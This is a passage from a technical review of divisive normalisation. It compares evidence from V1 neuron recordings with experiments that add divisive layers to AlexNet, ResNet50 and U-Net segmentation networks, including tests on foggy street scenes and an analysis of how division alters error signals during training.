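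Karantzas and colleagues contrast this with the usual view of inhibition as "blanket gain control". A broad divisor can push a neuron below its baseline. If the response is (0.2 + x) / (1 + p), with drive x and pool activity p, it is 0.2 for a grey screen and 0.1 for an image that gives no drive and a pool activity of 1. But any other image with no drive and the same pool activity would lower the response equally, so a broad pool can't explain why a particular feature suppresses a particular neuron. The result is therefore good evidence that broad inhibition doesn't account for all the suppression.

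Finding one feature that excites a neuron and another that suppresses it is weaker evidence for division. A neuron that computes ReLU(0.2 + a − b), where a and b are the amounts of two features in the image, would show the same pattern. Karantzas and colleagues found that activity changed roughly linearly between the exciting and suppressing features, which fits subtraction at least as well as division. A neuron could also have both a selective subtractive input and a broad divisor.

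The two studies can both be right about which features suppress a neuron, even though one finds features similar to the neuron's preferred one in the divisor and the other finds that distinct features lower firing. An image full of similar features also excites the neuron, so it would not be among the images that lower its firing most, however much it added to the divisor. To measure the divisor, an experimenter has to combine each feature with something that drives the neuron.

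### Why a good score doesn't identify division

A model's prediction score depends surprisingly little on whether its neurons show cross-orientation suppression, the best-known sign of gain control. In the divisive model of Burg and colleagues, a mask at right angles reduced the response of about half the model neurons by more than 10%. Almost no neurons in the model without division showed this effect, yet that model scored only 3 points lower. The three-layer network scored highest but showed cross-orientation suppression in fewer neurons than the divisive model did.

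Two models can also have the same score for different reasons. Suppose a neuron's response is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance. A model that predicts only the first part explains 50% of the variance, and so does a model that predicts only the second, although their predictions are unrelated.

Burg and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers of their convolutional network approximate division, because the network shows cross-orientation suppression and its first-layer filters resemble those of the divisive model. But subtraction followed by a ReLU can also produce this suppression, and they did not fit an equally flexible subtractive model. For these images, their scores show that V1 does more than add up rectified filter outputs, and that a selective divisor describes the neurons slightly better than a uniform one.

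The fits are even less informative about networks trained on images. In *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*, Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler (2023) take the rarer suppression in the three-layer network as a hint that networks trained on a task may not learn division by themselves. But that network was trained to predict recordings of V1 neurons, including suppressed ones, so it can't show what training to recognise objects in photographs produces.

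### A shared scale in AlexNet

One can also fit a divisive model to the units of an image network and measure how much of the scale that filter outputs share in photographs remains to be divided out. The autoencoder's scaling latent targets the same shared scale.

For example, suppose two units share a scale v, which is 1 for half of all images and 3 for the other half. Each unit's output is v or −v, and the signs are independent. The outputs are uncorrelated, because their product is negative as often as it is positive. But their squares are either both 1 or both 9, so they are perfectly correlated. Subtracting part of one output from the other doesn't remove this dependence, since the result is still three times as large when v is 3. Dividing both outputs by v removes it completely.

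Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Integrating Flexible Normalization into Mid-Level Representations of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for such a shared scale in the second convolutional layer of an AlexNet already trained on ImageNet. For each of the layer's 256 channels, they compared its output at one position with its outputs at eight surrounding positions. Even where the filters overlapped by less than 20%, the squared outputs were correlated, often more strongly in some directions than in others.

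They then fitted a model of "flexible" normalisation, which estimates the probability that the centre and surround share a scale in a given image and includes the surround in the divisor only to that extent. The surround suppresses the centre within a uniform texture, where the probability is high, but should have little effect where the two belong to different objects. Standard divisive normalisation instead uses the same pool at every position, whatever the image contains.

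Normalisation reduced the mutual information between centre and surround (how much knowing one output reduces uncertainty about the other) in 2,032 of the 2,048 pairs. A simpler model that always assumed a shared scale reduced it by less. The original AlexNet therefore still had this dependence at the output of its second convolution. It has a built-in divider after its first convolution, but that divider works at one position at a time and isn't designed to remove a scale shared across positions.

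The third layer's outputs were much less dependent across space. The original design has a divider and a maximum pooling layer between the two layers, so this result doesn't necessarily show that AlexNet learns to normalise there. Deeper features may also repeat less often across an image. Testing an untrained AlexNet and a version without the second divider would help to separate these explanations.

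Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz showed that division would make the second layer's outputs less redundant. They did not retrain the network with their normalisation or measure its effect on accuracy, so their result does not show that the network needs division to recognise objects.

### Adding division to image classifiers

AlexNet's built-in normalisation layers improve its accuracy slightly. *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (2018) reports that retraining the network without them lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 57.0% to 55.7%. The designers of the deeper VGG networks found no significant benefit from the same kind of layer. Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz mention the untested explanation that extra depth lets a network reproduce some of the effect of normalisation.

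*Brain-inspired weighted normalization for CNN image classification* fits this explanation. It reports that a divisive layer with trainable weights and a more realistic surround beat other forms of normalisation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a larger advantage in shallow networks. But a deeper network has more ways to improve in general, so it could make up the difference in accuracy without performing division.

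In *Divisive Feature Normalization Improves Image Recognition Performance in AlexNet* (2022), Miller, Chung and Miller added a learned divisive step after the ReLU in all five convolutional layers. They arranged the channels in a line and made each channel's influence on another decay exponentially with the distance between them. This generally raised accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, whether the network also used batch normalisation, group normalisation or neither. Division followed by batch normalisation performed best.

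They also tested networks with layer normalisation but don't include these among the cases in which division always helped. One possible explanation is that layer normalisation already divides by current activity, so adding another division may help less. But group normalisation also divides by current activity, and networks with it did benefit.

The extra division also changed what the networks learned. The first layer's filters became more sensitive to fine patterns, and activity in the divided layers became sparser, with fewer units accounting for more of the total. The different features could account for some or all of the higher accuracy with division, so Miller and colleagues' comparison does not isolate the effect of applying gain control to the same features.

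ResNet50 gave a different result. Pogoncheff and colleagues added several components modelled on cortex to its first group of blocks and trained it on small ImageNet images. One was "tuned normalisation", which divides each channel's output by 1 plus a weighted sum of the channels at the same position. Each channel's largest weight is on the channel halfway around the circular numbering, so no two channels have the same strongest suppressor. Channel numbers are arbitrary before training, so training has to arrange the features to fit this scheme.

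| Measure | ResNet50 | With tuned normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 61.3% | 60.8% |
| Similarity to V1 in response properties | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Similarity in surround effects alone | 0.820 | 0.852 |
| Prediction of V1 responses | 0.295 | 0.274 |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 27.8% | 28.3% |

Accuracy fell slightly, which is expected if the network already had the gain control it needed or needed none. The similarity scores compare the distribution of properties such as orientation tuning across the network's units with their distribution across monkey neurons. By this measure, the network became a little more like V1, but it became worse at predicting individual V1 responses to images.

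The researchers also built a network with four cortical components, including one that gives more space to the centre of the image. Removing tuned normalisation lowered the network's similarity to V1's response properties from 0.852 to 0.820 but changed its accuracy by only 0.1 points. This divisive layer would therefore be worth keeping to make a network more like cortex, but learning it would do little to improve classification.

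Other additions helped more. Veerabadran (2021), in *Bio-Inspired Learnable Divisive Normalization for ANNs*, reports that a learnable divisive layer raised the accuracy of a nine-layer VGG on 100 ImageNet classes and let it learn from fewer examples. Cirincione, Verrier and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Divisive Normalization in CNNs Improves Robustness to Common Image Corruptions*, report that adding divisive normalisation to a network with a stage modelled on V1 preserved 99% of its accuracy on clean images and raised its accuracy on corrupted images by a relative 18%.

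Pogoncheff and colleagues put the same kind of divisive block into ResNet50, and accuracy on corrupted images did not improve overall. The effect of added division evidently depends on the rest of the network, so one experiment can't show whether vision networks in general lack division.

### Division in fog

Clean photographs may be a poor test of gain control because their contrast varies less than it does in the world. Fog reduces contrast more for distant objects than for near ones, so a network can't compensate by rescaling the whole image. Two studies used fog to test segmentation networks, which assign a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect score is 1.

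Hernández-Cámara, Laparra and Malo (2022), in *Neural Networks with Divisive normalization for image segmentation*, trained U-Nets, a common design for segmentation, on clear photographs of German streets. Without divisive normalisation, the network scored 0.73 on clear images and 0.55 in moderate fog. Adding one divisive layer at the input left the clear-image score unchanged and lowered the fog score to 0.52. Using four layers, spread over the half of the network that extracts features, raised the scores to 0.78 on clear images and 0.61 in fog.

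The first divisive layer, at the input, could only adjust brightness and colour, and it acted much like a square root on each colour channel. The second acted on edge detectors and brought out distant edges that the fog had almost hidden. So if adding one divisive layer doesn't help a network, that is poor evidence that the network already has gain control, because the layer may be in the wrong place.

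In a follow-up, *Why Divisive Normalization works in image segmentation?*, Hernández-Cámara, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2024) averaged scores over ten training runs and added foggy scenes to the training set of some networks.

| Test images | Clear training, no division | Clear training, division | Clear and foggy training, no division | Clear and foggy training, division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear streets | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
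| Heavy fog | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Night | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Driving simulator | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

A network trained only on clear streets had not learned enough tolerance to fog, and adding division partly compensated. But training on foggy images helped far more, raising the plain network's score from 0.40 to 0.77. The design can evidently handle fog without a divisive layer if it is trained on foggy images. The network may have learned gain control using its ReLUs and biases, or it may have learned separate detectors for clear and foggy objects. We can't tell which from the scores, but we might by comparing its units' contrast-response curves before and after foggy training.

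Division still helped on images unlike any in the training set, such as those from the driving simulator. The trained networks also used the division. When Hernández-Cámara and colleagues injected activity into the units around a given unit, that unit's gain fell, and the effect was stronger in deeper layers. This check is useful because a network could learn weights that make an added divider almost inactive.

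### Easier training or a missing computation?

A normalisation layer changes how a network learns as well as what it computes. During training, error signals pass backwards through the network and determine how each weight should change, and the layer's division alters these signals too. If adding such a layer raises accuracy, the gain could come from either the new computation or the change in learning.

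Eyono and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers to classify small pictures of clothing whose brightness varied at random. The inhibitory units learned to normalise activity through a separate objective, and the researchers blocked the classification error from passing back through these units. Activity in these networks closely resembled activity in a network with built-in layer normalisation, but the weights changed very differently during training. This fits the earlier finding that these networks matched the accuracy of built-in layer normalisation only once the researchers also normalised the error signals.

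Built-in layer normalisation changes the errors in three ways. It subtracts their mean over the layer, divides them by the spread of the layer's activity, and removes the part that correlates with the units' activity. Subtracting the mean alone matched the accuracy of layer normalisation, but neither of the other changes did so alone. If three units have errors of 3, 1 and 2, subtracting the mean gives 1, −1 and 0. The second unit's error changes sign, so its weights move in the opposite direction.

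This result has limits. The networks were small, and a change in brightness shifts the whole image by a constant, which may be why subtracting the mean helped so much. Eyono and colleagues warn that photographs, whose contrast also varies, might require more. The divisive layers that other researchers added to AlexNet and the U-Nets do not subtract the mean from activity.

Division can nevertheless subtract something close to a mean from the errors. Take a layer of positive activities xᵢ with outputs

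yᵢ = xᵢ / (s + Σₖ xₖ)

If eᵢ is the error for output i, the chain rule gives the error for xᵢ:

(eᵢ − Σₖ eₖyₖ) / (s + Σₖ xₖ)

The subtracted sum is the same for every unit. If s is 1 and three units each have an activity of 1, every output is 0.25. Errors of 3, 1 and 2 then each lose 1.5, becoming 1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 before the final division by 4. This subtraction reduces the mean error by three quarters, from 2 to 0.5, although the layer subtracts nothing from the activity. An added divider could therefore help a network learn in much the same way as the error signals did in the experiment of Eyono and colleagues.

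That makes the improvement of 1 to 2 points in AlexNet weak evidence that the network lacked gain control. Division helped even alongside batch normalisation, which already makes training easier, so easier training may not fully explain the improvement. But batch normalisation subtracts the mean of each channel's errors over many images, not across channels, so the two layers could help training in different ways. Training the divided AlexNet with the divisor treated as a constant in the backward pass would test this. If the improvement disappeared, it must have depended on how division changes the errors.

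The fog results are harder to explain by easier training alone. The scores of the same trained U-Nets differed by only 0.02 on clear streets but by 0.08 in heavy fog, which suggests that the division matters while the network processes an image. One could test this by running a trained network on a foggy scene with its divisors frozen at their values for the clear version. If its score fell to about 0.40, its advantage in fog would depend on divisors that adjust to the image.
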